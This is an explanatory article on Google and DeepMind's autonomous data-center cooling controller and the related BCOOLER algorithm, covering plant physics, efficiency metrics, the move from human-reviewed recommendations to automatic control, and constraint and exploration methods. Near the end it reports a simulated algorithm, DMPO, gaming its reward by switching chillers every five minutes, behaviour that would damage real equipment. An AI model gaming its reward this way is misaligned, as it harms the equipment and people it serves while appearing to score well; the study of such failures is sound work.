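# Google's autonomous data-center cooling controller: how it works, what it saved and what kept it in bounds

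## What does a data center's cooling plant do, and what can a controller change?

Google's autonomous cooling controller is software that sets targets for the machines that cool the company's data centers. Google built it with DeepMind, the London AI laboratory it bought in 2014. The work began that year with neural networks (programs that learn patterns from recorded examples) that predicted how efficiently a data center would run. By 2016 a system was recommending settings, which operators vetted and carried out. Since 2018 a controller has applied its own settings without a person approving each one. Google reported energy savings from both systems.

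Google has described its own controller only briefly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment firm Trane, gives a fuller account of a closely related algorithm, BCOOLER. The researchers call it similar to the one in Google's data centers. BCOOLER ran the cooling of some university buildings and of a commercial complex with shops, apartments and a clinic.

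### The path of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that a data center's servers draw ends up as heat. The servers stand in rows of racks, with a cold aisle in front of each row and a hot aisle behind it. Fans pull air from the cold aisle across the electronics and push it into the hot aisle. In *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, written for the US Department of Energy, Van Geet and Sickinger (2024) put the rise in air temperature across a server at 10°F to more than 40°F.

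Air handlers, which are units with a fan and a coil of water pipe, draw in the hot air, pass it over the coil, where the water absorbs its heat, and blow it back into the cold aisle. Here a controller can change the speed of each fan and the opening of each water valve, according to *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 Google paper by Lazic, Lu and colleagues.

Pumps carry the warmed water to the chiller plant, which consists of the chillers, cooling towers and pumps that cool the water and release the building's heat outdoors. A chiller is a large refrigeration machine whose compressor moves heat from the chilled water into a separate loop of condenser water. Other pumps send the condenser water to the cooling towers, where some of it evaporates into moving outdoor air and carries heat away. The rest, now cooler, returns to the chiller.

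The weather limits how cold the towers can make the water, because they cannot cool it below the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. The drier the air, the further this reading falls below the ordinary air temperature. Van Geet and Sickinger recommend a tower that cools water to within 5°F to 7°F of the wet-bulb temperature.

Real plants vary from this scheme. *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, the 2014 white paper by the Google engineer Jim Gao that began the company's work on the subject, describes a site where the towers alone cool the servers until the towers reach full capacity, and chillers are added only in summer. In winter, when the towers might ice up, the site runs drycoolers, which pass heat to the outdoor air through a closed circuit.

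### Measuring the overhead

Two ratios recur in claims about cooling efficiency. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, covers the whole building:

PUE = total energy used by the building ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead at all. Van Geet and Sickinger give 1.6 for an average data center and say that a few very efficient ones get below 1.1. Google's fleet went from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, by Gao's figures. At 1.12, every 100 kilowatt-hours used for computing requires another 12 for cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead. Gao warns that PUE is a ratio and doesn't measure total consumption. Adding servers to a half-empty hall, for example, can lower PUE while raising the electricity bill, because the overhead is spread over more computing.

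The other ratio, kW/ton, measures only cooling. It is the electric power that the cooling equipment draws for each ton of cooling it delivers, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kW. Suppose the servers in a hall give off 2,800 kW of heat, or 800 tons. A cooling system that draws 480 kW to remove that heat runs at 0.6 kW/ton, the best of the three grades in the Energy Department guide. At 1.1 kW/ton, which the guide grades as standard, the system would draw 880 kW. Cooling alone would then add 0.31 to the PUE, compared with 0.17 at 0.6 kW/ton.

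### Setpoints and who sets them

A setpoint is a target value that a machine's own controller tries to hold, such as the temperature set on a household thermostat. In a chiller plant, a setpoint may be a water temperature, a flow rate or a pressure, and these values are controlled at more than one level.

Each machine has its own control loop, which is the lowest layer of control. If a chiller's setpoint for the water it sends out is 44°F, its built-in controller runs the compressor harder or more gently until a sensor reads 44°F. Google's air handlers have similar loops. Lazic and colleagues found that because these loops run independently, some air handlers can settle into doing little while others run at full capacity. A layer of supervisory software readjusts them.

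The rule-based controller, known in the trade as the "sequence of operations", sits above the machine loops and decides which machines run and what setpoint each one gets. Engineers write its rules from experience and basic physics. Luo and colleagues point out that it is hard to write rules that come near the best efficiency in all conditions, because there are many possible settings and weather and load also affect the result.

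A learned controller works at the same level as the rules and supplies some of the values that the rules would otherwise supply. The chiller still runs its own loop to reach 44°F; what changes is who picked 44. Between the two, the local control system (the on-site software that passes commands to the equipment) checks each command and can alter it. At one of the two BCOOLER sites the controller had twelve settings, which it could revise every five minutes:

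| Equipment | Setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Chilled-water temperature, one setting for each of three chillers | 40–52°F |
| Chillers | Number running with compressors on | 0–3 |
| Cooling towers | Number running | 1–3 |
| Cooling towers | Temperature of the water they return | 40–100°F |
| Condenser-water pumps | Number running | 1–3 |
| Condenser-water pumps | Flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
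| Chilled-water pumps | Number running | 1–3 |
| Chilled-water pumps | Pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |
| Chillers in free-cooling mode | Number in use | 0–3 |
| Chillers in free-cooling mode | Chilled-water temperature | 42–52°F |

This is a longer list than Google's own controller had. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER added choices such as how many chillers and pumps to run. But hand-written rules, rather than the learned model, chose the number of chillers, partly because the plant did not allow a chiller to switch on and off more than once in two hours.

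### Why the best settings are hard to find

One row of that table is the temperature of the water that the towers return. A chiller moves heat from the chilled water to the warmer condenser water, and it runs more efficiently when the temperature gap between the two is smaller, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *WaterSense at Work* (2012). Colder tower water therefore saves compressor power, but it takes more fan power. The power a fan draws rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan that turns 30% faster needs more than twice the power. As the water nears the wet-bulb temperature, each further degree of cooling takes more fan power, and past some point the extra fan power exceeds the compressor power saved.

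The most efficient condenser-water temperature depends on the load, the outdoor temperature, the humidity and the number of chillers and towers running, according to Luo and colleagues. The rule-based controller at their site kept one fixed target. FacilitiesNet, a trade publication, reports in *Chilled Water And Condenser Loop Control Offer Energy Efficiency Opportunities* that most plants likewise "set it and forget it". BCOOLER chose lower temperatures on average, which used more power in the towers but less in the plant as a whole. The team compared a small set of moments matched for weather and load, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

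Colder water is not always better, though. A column in Chemical Processing describes an engineer who modelled the same choice and found that running the towers for the coldest water was usually worthwhile. His exceptions included humid weather with a light load, and cool seasons when the chiller reached its lowest workable condenser pressure.

The number of machines running also affects power use. Two tower fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, for roughly a quarter of the power, so spreading the work over more towers tends to save power. Chillers, however, lose efficiency at low load. In mild weather at one of the BCOOLER sites, running two chillers used more power than running one when the load was about 200 tons, but less when it was 800 tons.

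A cooling plant has too many combinations of settings to tune by trial and error. Luo and colleagues counted about 10 million with only four values for each continuous setting. Gao wrote in 2014 that operators at Google's sites could not test the combinations while load and weather kept changing and the servers needed stable conditions. Gao also wrote that standard engineering formulas often had large errors because they left out how the machines affect one another. The plant also changes with age, as scale and dirt build up inside chillers over months and years and temperature sensors drift.

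How often a controller has to revise its choices is less clear. In the plant simulated in *Optimization of the water-cooled chiller plant system operation*, resetting the condenser-water temperature once a day saved about as much energy as resetting it every hour. For that setting, at least, acting every few minutes may save little extra energy.

### Free cooling

In cold or dry weather, the towers can provide the cooling without the chillers' compressors. Engineers call this free cooling, though the fans and pumps still draw power. Typically, a heat exchanger lets the tower water cool the chilled water directly. When the towers can provide only part of the cooling, they precool the water and the chillers do the rest. Van Geet and Sickinger recommend this arrangement for places where the wet-bulb temperature stays below 55°F for at least 3,000 hours a year, about a third of the time. Running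 the chilled water warmer increases the number of hours when free cooling is possible.

During free cooling, when the towers work without the chillers, warmer tower water can save energy. Gao's team raised the temperature of the water going to the server floor by 3°F, partly by letting the towers return warmer water. They compared three weeks of operation with a year and a half at the lower temperature, using only periods with similar server load and wet-bulb temperature. When the towers worked alone, PUE fell by about 0.005, which at a PUE of 1.1 is a twentieth of all the overhead. There was no compressor power to save, so colder water had only been using extra fan power. When the chillers were also running, the difference vanished, because at that site they start only once the towers are at full capacity. BCOOLER saved energy with colder tower water, but a controller that applied this as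 a general rule would have wasted power at Google's site.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score and adjusts its choices to raise the score over time. Its standard terms describe the cooling plant well.

The state is the information the program has when it chooses settings. For BCOOLER it was 50 sensor readings, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. The action is a full set of values for the twelve settings. The reward is the score, in this case the negative of the plant's energy use over the next five minutes, so using less energy scores higher. The reward doesn't measure whether the building stays cool, so temperature limits have to be set separately.

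A policy is the rule a controller uses to pick an action from the state. The rule-based controller is already a policy, written by hand by engineers. Learning a better one requires a way to judge an action before taking it. The action-value function provides this, as a learned estimate of what will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose the load is 600 tons and the choice is between tower water at 65°F and at 70°F. The function might predict an average draw of 360 kW for the colder water and 372 kW for the warmer, and a policy that picks the action with the lower predicted draw would choose 65°F.

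BCOOLER trained an ensemble of ten networks on the same data, each from a different random start. How closely their predictions agree helps show whether to trust an estimate. If all ten predict between 358 and 362 kW for the 65°F option, the estimate is probably sound. If their predictions range from 320 to 400 kW, the plant has probably seldom run that way before, and the estimate is unreliable.

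Exploration means deliberately trying settings whose effect is uncertain, to learn from them. A plant under fixed rules produces logs in which the settings hardly vary, and a network cannot learn the effect of a change that never occurred. Lazic and colleagues tested the value of exploration on one of Google's server floors, with a separate controller for the air handlers. They trained one model on three hours of deliberate random variation, within safe limits, and another on a week of ordinary logs, which was 56 times as much data. Power and water for the floor cost about 6.5% less under the first model than under the second.

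### When cooling fails

Exploration on a live plant puts working servers at risk. Industry guidelines cited by Van Geet and Sickinger recommend keeping the air entering a server between 64.4°F and 80.6°F. Servers can work in hotter air, but they run less reliably, and their fans speed up and draw more power. Lazic and colleagues list slower computing and damaged equipment as consequences of high temperatures, and a severe enough failure stops the service.

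That happened in November 2025 at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that handles trillions of dollars of trades a day for the exchange operator CME Group. The day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode without following the procedure, according to a confidential report that Bloomberg saw and Carrier Management (2025) relayed. CyrusOne, the building's owner, first reported a "chiller plant failure" in an email that TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure* quotes. It later said that workers had not properly drained the towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system overloaded, and the first repair attempts made the problem worse.

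Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported that CME told clients at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on Thanksgiving that it had halted its markets, which stayed shut for more than ten hours. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because the information it had pointed to a short outage, according to a person cited in Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). Data center operators commonly aim for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so ten hours would use up more than a century of permitted downtime. The errors at Aurora were human, and industry executives told Bloomberg that the site had neither basic automatic temperature controls nor automation that could override a worker's mistake.

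## How did Google go from predicting efficiency to automatic control?

Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer who helped design and run Google's data centers, began the work in his "20 percent time", the part of the week that Google let employees spend on their own projects. He learned the method from an online course. Google already had the data. Joe Kava, its vice president for data centers, wrote in *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014) that the company calculated PUE every 30 seconds and tracked the server load, the outdoor air and the settings of the cooling equipment.

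### 2014: a model for engineers to consult

Gao's network took in 19 numbers describing a data center at one moment and predicted its PUE. Two were the power drawn by the servers and by the network room. Six described the weather, including wind direction. The other eleven described the cooling plant, including how many chillers, towers and pumps were running, how fast the pumps turned and the target water temperature for the towers.

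The network had five layers of 50 nodes between its inputs and its output. Each node multiplied each number it received by a weight, added up the results, applied an S-shaped function to the sum and sent the result to the next layer. Training started with random weights. The program compared the network's predicted PUE with the recorded value, adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error, and repeated this hundreds or thousands of times.

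The records contained 184,435 samples, taken five minutes apart over about two years. Gao trained the model on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. Its predictions on the test data differed from the true PUE by 0.004 on average, which Kava presented as 99.6% accuracy. That percentage makes the model look a little better than it is, because most of any PUE is the fixed 1.0 that represents the computing itself. At a PUE of 1.10, the overhead is only 0.10, so an error of 0.004 is 4% of the overhead.

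The test was also fairly easy. Gao shuffled the samples before splitting them, so nearly every test sample had a neighbor in the training set from five minutes earlier or later, when the plant was in almost the same state. The average error therefore measures how well the network filled gaps in a period it was trained on. Predicting a later year, or a plant with new equipment, would be harder. The errors also grew when PUE rose above 1.14, because the records held few samples in that range.

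Engineers used the model to simulate changes by varying one input, holding the others fixed and reading off the predicted PUE. The heat content of the outdoor air mattered most, closely followed by the server load. One of these simulations predicted that the 3°F rise in water temperature would lower PUE by about 0.005, and the engineers later measured that drop on the real plant. The predicted gain was barely larger than the model's average error, so they needed the three weeks of measurements to trust the prediction.

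On another occasion, electrical work forced a site to reroute about 40% of its server traffic for several days, which would normally have raised its PUE. The team simulated different combinations of machines, drew on the local staff's knowledge of the plant, and chose a setup with a PUE about 0.02 lower than the previous one.

The model also helped Google find faulty data. Google had decided in 2011 to count natural gas in its PUE figures and installed automatic gas meters at its data centers. Some meters sent one pulse per thousand cubic feet of gas, others used different ratios, and the units got mixed up. Whenever a site burned gas, its reported PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 above the model's prediction. The local teams noticed this gap, which was at least five times the model's average error.

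In all of these cases, people asked the questions and acted on the answers. Gao wrote that analysts and operators should use their own judgment about the predictions. "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations," Kava said at a conference in May 2014, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* (2014), which also reported that the tool would not take over managing any Google data center.

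### 2016: settings that operators entered by hand

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Gao watched the match and emailed Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, to suggest that a data center was a similar game, with a score to improve, moves to choose from and rules to obey. Gao says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that Suleyman flew to California with a team two weeks later. By July Google was reporting cuts of up to 40% in the energy used for cooling.

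The 2014 network matched each set of readings to the PUE at the same moment. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the new system, an ensemble of networks trained on the average future PUE. A cooling plant holds a lot of water and responds slowly, so a setting that saves power now may use more power half an hour later, and a model trained only on current PUE cannot predict this.

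Two other ensembles predicted the temperature and pressure in the data center over the next hour. The system used these predictions to screen out recommendations that were efficient but would take the plant outside its operating limits.

In their 2016 post, Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining how they had built the system. Later documents explain parts of this. *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind applied for in January 2017, comes closest, and both Evans and Gao are among its inventors. The 2018 paper by Lazic and colleagues and the 2022 paper on BCOOLER describe other controllers.

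In the patent, the software first divides each continuous setting into steps, so that a valve position between 0 and 1 becomes 21 values spaced 0.05 apart. It then lists every possible combination of settings, such as a tower temperature of 68 degrees, a pump speed of 500 rpm and ten cooling units running. The temperature and pressure networks predict the effects of each combination, and the software discards any predicted to break a limit.

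The PUE ensemble then scores the combinations that remain. Its networks give different answers because each one trained on a different sample of the data or has a different structure. The software can combine their answers like this:

score = average predicted PUE + λ × standard deviation of the predictions

Here λ is a fixed number that sets how heavily disagreement counts, and the software picks the combination with the lowest score. Suppose the networks predict an average PUE of 1.100 for one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and an average of 1.098 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.006. With λ at 1, the scores are 1.102 and 1.104, so the software picks the first, on which the networks agree more closely. If the plus sign becomes a minus, the scores are 1.098 and 1.092, and the software picks the second to learn more about it. Evans and colleagues call the first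 mode exploitation and the second exploration.

The patent describes ways the invention could work, so it does not show which of these rules Google used in 2016. It also allows the chosen settings to go either to an operator's screen or straight to the control system "without user interaction".

In 2016, operators vetted the system's recommendations and carried them out, according to Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Gao told Sequoia Capital that the pilot was not an autonomous control system, and that experts like him reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. News reports from 2016, however, described a system that was already in control. A Bloomberg story in Data Center Knowledge, *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016), said that it controlled parts of Google's data centers.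 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that it "controls about 120 variables", according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Using AI to Cut Its Power Bill*. The engineers' accounts are more reliable because they had built the system, and because Google would hardly have needed a second project to automate something that was already automatic.

Gao also described a session with plant operators at a data center in Iowa. They thought the recommended settings showed that the system had learned the wrong thing, but they tried them anyway, and energy use fell sharply. The settings stayed within limits that engineers had already set, such as the permitted temperatures, the minimum pump speeds and how quickly a chiller may switch on and off. So the operators could confirm that a setting was allowed, but they misjudged whether it was efficient, and a reviewer who rejected the settings on that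 basis would have lost the saving. Gao told this story years later, when he was running a company that sells similar controllers, so he had a commercial interest in it.

### Why the operators asked for automation

According to Gamble and Gao, the operators said the recommendations had taught them new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

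Gao said in the interview that the operators were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes to see the software's recommendations and then typing them in. At that rate, an operator handles 32 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and each one may change several settings. The 2018 controller acts every five minutes, which would mean 96 recommendations per shift. Peter Pellerzi, an engineer who works on building Google's data centers, said in the company podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that people who had to adjust the knobs every two minutes would lose their minds.

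Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data center operator, gave another reason for automation. He said it let the team make finer adjustments more often and with fewer mistakes, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*. He presumably meant mistakes in entering the values.

The complaint is plausible, but everyone who reports it worked for Google. Fuenffinger is also a named inventor on the patent application for the direct controller, *Integrating machine learning into control systems for industrial facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022). His account shows that at least one operator helped design the change, but it is weaker evidence of what the other operators thought.

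Full automation also meant that nobody would review each recommendation before it took effect. A person doing that could notice when a number looked wrong, as the local teams had with the gas meters, and refuse the recommendation. The direct controller came with automatic checks and fallbacks to replace that review. According to Gao, Suleyman and Kava decided to automate fully. About two years earlier, Kava had wanted his engineers to review the model's recommendations.

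### 2018: settings sent from the cloud

Before Google could automate the choice of settings, it had to find out whether software running in the cloud could operate such large machinery. Gao remembers standing in a 90-megawatt data center with a colleague and seeing a chiller the size of a bus start up next to them when the colleague submitted a code change from his laptop.

Google filed its first patent application for direct control in April 2017, nine months after it announced the recommendation system. It announced the direct controller in August 2018, but the controller had probably been running since the autumn of 2017. The announcement's performance graph begins in September 2017, and its caption describes nine months of improvement since the launch of autonomous control, to savings of about 30%.

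Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The cloud software takes in readings from thousands of sensors, and its networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets the safety limits and sends it back to the data center. The local control system checks the settings against its own limits and applies them. Operators supervise and can switch the controller off at any time.

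Most of this resembles the 2016 design, and Gao and colleagues cite the earlier patent as an example of software that could supply the settings. The main change is at the end of the cycle, where the local control system checks and enters the settings, as operators used to do. Google also limited the direct controller to a narrower range of settings than it might have allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability.

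In Iowa, operators had doubted a setting and then decided to try it. Under automatic control, their doubts come after the system has acted, when they can only override it or wait. Pellerzi describes watching the system turn down a chiller for no obvious reason. "You're like, what is it doing?" he said. A little later it sped up the fans and pumps slightly and got the same cooling for less power. He explained that it had been preparing for the weather two hours ahead, though he is an electrical engineer and says machine learning is not his subject, so his explanation may not be exact.

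## How does the controller choose its settings?

BCOOLER is the nearest thing to a published algorithm for Google's controller. Luo and colleagues call the two similar, and Jerry Luo, the paper's first author, was well placed to judge because he is also a named inventor on the patent application by Gao and colleagues for Google's direct controller. But the paper doesn't compare the two algorithms point by point, so BCOOLER's network sizes, time windows and thresholds may not apply to Google's plants.

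Luo and colleagues name some differences between BCOOLER and the data-center controller. BCOOLER ran several chillers, which gave it many more combinations of settings and more limits to respect. Its cooling demand also changed faster, because the load in a commercial building varies with the number of people inside, while the load in a Google data center is fairly stable. To handle these differences, the team added cooling engineers' knowledge to the core algorithm, including hand-picked inputs, hand-written rules and a way of discarding combinations early.

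The number of possible actions depends mostly on how finely one divides each continuous setting. BCOOLER's twelve settings give about 7 million combinations with four values for each continuous setting, and about 4 billion with ten. The comparison above can therefore hold even though Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that Google's controller had billions of potential actions, while Luo and colleagues counted about 10 million for BCOOLER.

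### The problem the controller solves

Luo and colleagues describe the task as finding the policy π that earns the highest expected reward within two kinds of limit:

maximize over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

subject to: x ≤ a_t ≤ y at every step t, and c(s_t, …, s_Tc) ≤ u

The reward r_t is higher when the plant uses less energy in step t, and E is the average over all possible outcomes under the policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The first limit, the action constraint, keeps each setting in the action a_t between a minimum x and a maximum y. The software can check this with certainty before it sends anything to the plant.

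The second limit is an observation constraint. The function c summarizes a sensor's readings over a coming period, for example as the highest water temperature in the next 15 minutes, so the controller has to predict them. The value of c must not exceed u.

For BCOOLER, γ is 1 and the sum stops after 15 minutes, so energy use counts equally in each of the first three five-minute steps and not at all after that. The researchers chose a fixed window partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than discounting. The formula allows different windows for energy and sensor readings, but BCOOLER used 15 minutes for both.

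BCOOLER's short prediction window cannot capture effects that arrive later, but most of its settings act fast enough to fit within it. A change in water flow, for example, takes full effect in about five minutes. The networks in the patent by Evans and colleagues predict half an hour, an hour or longer ahead.

Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run. To make that choice, the controller would have had to predict whether the chillers left running could carry the load for the next two hours. The team also left out the order in which the chillers take turns, because it changes only every few weeks.

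### What the networks learn to predict

Each of the ten networks takes in the 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings under consideration. It predicts the plant's average power and 24 sensor readings that have limits, all for the next 15 minutes.

The correct answers for training, called targets, come from the plant's own records. The power target is the average over the 15 minutes after each recorded moment. For a reading with an upper limit, the target is the highest value in that period, and for a reading with a lower limit, it is the lowest. Suppose that after one such moment the plant drew 400, 380 and 375 kW, while the chilled water measured 44.1°F, 44.6°F and 44.3°F. The power target is 385 kW. The temperature target is 44.6°F, since the water stays within its upper limit only if the highest reading does.

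Training rescales every target by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that kilowatts and degrees become comparable. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squared errors over all 25 predictions. The ten networks have the same structure, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call targets that come from what actually happened Monte Carlo targets. The usual alternative is temporal-difference learning, which takes the reward from one step and adds the network's own estimate of everything after it:

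target = r_t + γ Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1}))

In this formula Q is the action-value function and π(s_{t+1}) is the action that the policy would take next. Luo and colleagues rejected this method, called temporal-difference learning, for several reasons. The highest or lowest reading in a period is hard to work out from step-by-step estimates. The method can evaluate a policy other than the one that produced the records, but this is known to cause problems when a program learns from fixed records. It would also be slow, because every training example would need a search for the best next action. With about 10,000 examples in a month of data and 100,000 candidate actions for each, a single pass would take about a billion evaluations.

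Monte Carlo targets also have a drawback, because they record what happened under whichever controller was running. The network therefore estimates the effect of taking an action now and then continuing as that controller did, but the new controller may continue differently. Only two more decisions follow the first in a 15-minute window, which limits the error. Estimating values this way is called behavior value estimation, which is the B in BCOOLER.

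The team retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far. The retrained networks changed the controller's choices, which produced new data for the next day's training. Luo and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They ran it directly on working plants, without a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning, but not Google's data-center controller, because the controller has no public primary source.

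A plant sampled every five minutes produces only around 300 samples a day, and the facility managers expected the controller to match the existing rules within a few weeks. Google's controller seems to have had far more data to learn from. A graph in Gamble and Gao's post shows its training examples rising from about 12 million to more than 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. These can't all be five-minute samples of a whole plant, because one plant would need more than 700 years to produce 80 million of them. The post doesn't define an example, so these totals can't be compared directly with the 300 samples a day.

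### One five-minute cycle

BCOOLER had to choose its settings within one minute of receiving fresh readings. It first listed candidates by drawing random values around the current value of each continuous setting, favoring small changes. For example, if the smallest permitted change to a temperature is 0.5°F and the largest is 8°F, changes of 0.5 to 1°F, 1 to 2°F, 2 to 4°F and 4 to 8°F are equally likely, so half of the draws stay within 2°F of the current value. This allows both fine adjustments and occasional large ones.

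The software then built up combinations one setting at a time, dropping any that broke an action constraint before adding the next setting. For example, if a limit ruled out a certain number of towers with a certain flow, the software didn't have to list the thousands of longer combinations that contained that pair. This usually left about 100,000 candidates. If more remained, the software randomly kept about that many. The candidates always included settings for both ordinary operation and free cooling, and the plant did not use the settings that didn't apply.

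Next, the ten networks made their 25 predictions for every candidate, or about 25 million numbers in all. For each prediction the software calculated the average across the networks, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how far they disagree. It kept a candidate only if every constrained reading passed this test:

μ + ασ ≤ u

The constant α sets how heavily the networks' disagreement, σ, counts, and BCOOLER used 1. For an upper limit, the controller adds σ to the prediction, so a candidate on which the networks disagree must have a prediction further below the limit to pass. For a lower limit, it subtracts σ.

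With a margin of one standard deviation, a candidate that only just passed would still break its limit about one time in six, if σ measured the true error and the errors followed a bell curve. Luo and colleagues accepted this because the plants could tolerate a small amount of violation and nobody can guarantee a future sensor reading. They claim that the limits hold if the predictions are right.

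The limits apply to sensor readings, so the networks can also learn to correct for faulty sensors. In some cases the chilled water had a limit of 45°F, measured by a sensor in the pipe that all the chillers fed. The sensors inside the chillers had drifted and read 2°F higher than the shared sensor, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the shared sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F, and the shared sensor read 45°F. A rule that copied the limit into the chiller's setpoint would have wasted power by making the water colder than necessary.

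In 95% of cycles the software then picked the remaining candidate with the lowest value of μ + ασ for energy. The patent by Evans and colleagues gives the same rule for exploitation, but with PUE instead of plant power. An uncertain candidate is picked only if its predicted power is low enough to make up for the uncertainty penalty.

In the other 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day, the software explored. It gave each remaining candidate a score of −μ + ασ, so uncertainty raised the score, and then made a random choice in which a higher score meant a higher chance:

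probability of a candidate = e^(β × score) ÷ sum of e^(β × score) over all remaining candidates

The constant β controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. The controller used the same filtered list for exploration and exploitation, so even an experimental setting had to be predicted to stay within the limits. If the filter removed every candidate, the plant went back to its rule-based controller.

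In Google's 2018 design, as Gamble and Gao describe it, the software calculates its confidence in each action and eliminates those with low confidence. This is stricter than penalizing uncertainty, because no predicted saving can make up for low confidence. Gamble and Gao don't mention exploration, and a firm cutoff would rule out the most uncertain settings, which are the ones the software could learn most from by trying.

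BCOOLER's main numbers were:

| Part of the design | Value |
|---|---|
| Inputs to each network | 50 sensor readings and 12 settings |
| Predictions from each network | 1 for energy and 24 for constrained readings |
| Networks in the ensemble | 10 |
| Hidden layers | 1 shared, then 2 for each prediction, with 128 units in each layer |
| Learning rate (size of the weight adjustments in training) | 0.001 |
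| Prediction window | 15 minutes |
| Candidates per cycle | About 100,000 |
| Weight on disagreement (α) | 1 |
| Share of cycles spent exploring | 5% |
| Exploration constant (β) | 0.01 |
| Retraining | Daily |

### An example with three candidates

Suppose that only three candidates are available and that the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted power, μ | Disagreement, σ | Highest water temperature, μ | Disagreement, σ | Temperature μ + σ |
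|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 kW | 5 kW | 44.8°F | 0.5°F | 45.3°F |
| B | 360 kW | 4 kW | 44.2°F | 0.3°F | 44.5°F |
| C | 363 kW | 15 kW | 44.0°F | 0.6°F | 44.6°F |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit. But the networks' temperature predictions differ by 0.5°F. Adding that to the predicted temperature gives 45.3°F, which is over the limit, so the filter drops Candidate A.

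When the software exploits, it adds the disagreement to the predicted power. B comes to 364 kW and C to 378 kW, so it picks B. When it explores, it subtracts the disagreement, which gives 356 kW for B and 348 kW for C. C now has the better score because its true power might be well below the estimate.

If the software tries C and the plant draws 345 kW, the next day's training will lower the prediction for settings like C and reduce the disagreement about them, and the software may start choosing C in ordinary cycles. If the plant draws 380 kW, the experiment uses an extra 20 kW for five minutes, or less than 2 kilowatt-hours. The greater risk is to the temperature, which is why the filter comes first.

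How often BCOOLER would pick C depends on β. With the formula as printed, scores in kilowatts and β at 0.01, it would pick C 52% of the time and B 48%. Luo and colleagues also call β a temperature, which usually divides the score instead of multiplying it. If it did here, BCOOLER would pick C almost every time. The paper doesn't make clear which version the software used, so BCOOLER's exploration may have been almost random or concentrated on the most promising candidates.

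### Why the software searches

Many reinforcement-learning systems train a second network, a policy network, that turns the sensor readings directly into an action, which is much faster than scoring 100,000 candidates. Luo and colleagues decided against it because there were 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings, and it is difficult to build a network whose outputs satisfy all of them at once.

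Training a policy network to respect the limits would have required carefully tuning the trade-offs in its reward, such as how many kilowatt-hours of savings would justify letting the water run one degree too warm for five minutes. The team had already found it very hard to get specific penalty values of this kind.

*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a later simulation study by several of the same researchers, illustrates the difficulty. The researchers wanted a controller that ran one of two chillers at a time, switched between them every few hours to spread the wear, and kept the temperature between 50°F and 60°F. They combined these aims in one reward with seven adjustable numbers, which they chose by testing many combinations. They still had to set the temperature limits in the reward to 53°F and 57°F to get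 acceptable results.

One of the algorithms the researchers tested, DMPO, which trains a policy network, exploited the reward. The reward included points for using both chillers equally, and DMPO collected them early by switching the chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real chillers. DMPO still earned a higher total reward than the controller whose behavior the researchers preferred, even though that controller used 10% less energy.

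The fault was in the reward, so searching over actions with the same reward could have led to the same behavior. BCOOLER avoids this by keeping the limits out of the reward. Its networks predict a sensor reading, and the software then compares the prediction with the limit, so an engineer can change a limit without retraining the networks.

The number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of settings, but the controller still has only one minute to choose. The search also tends to pick settings whose power use the networks underestimate, because it looks for the lowest prediction among 100,000 candidates. The ασ penalty partly corrects for this, because the networks are more likely to disagree about settings that seldom appear in the data.

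### A model that ignored the settings

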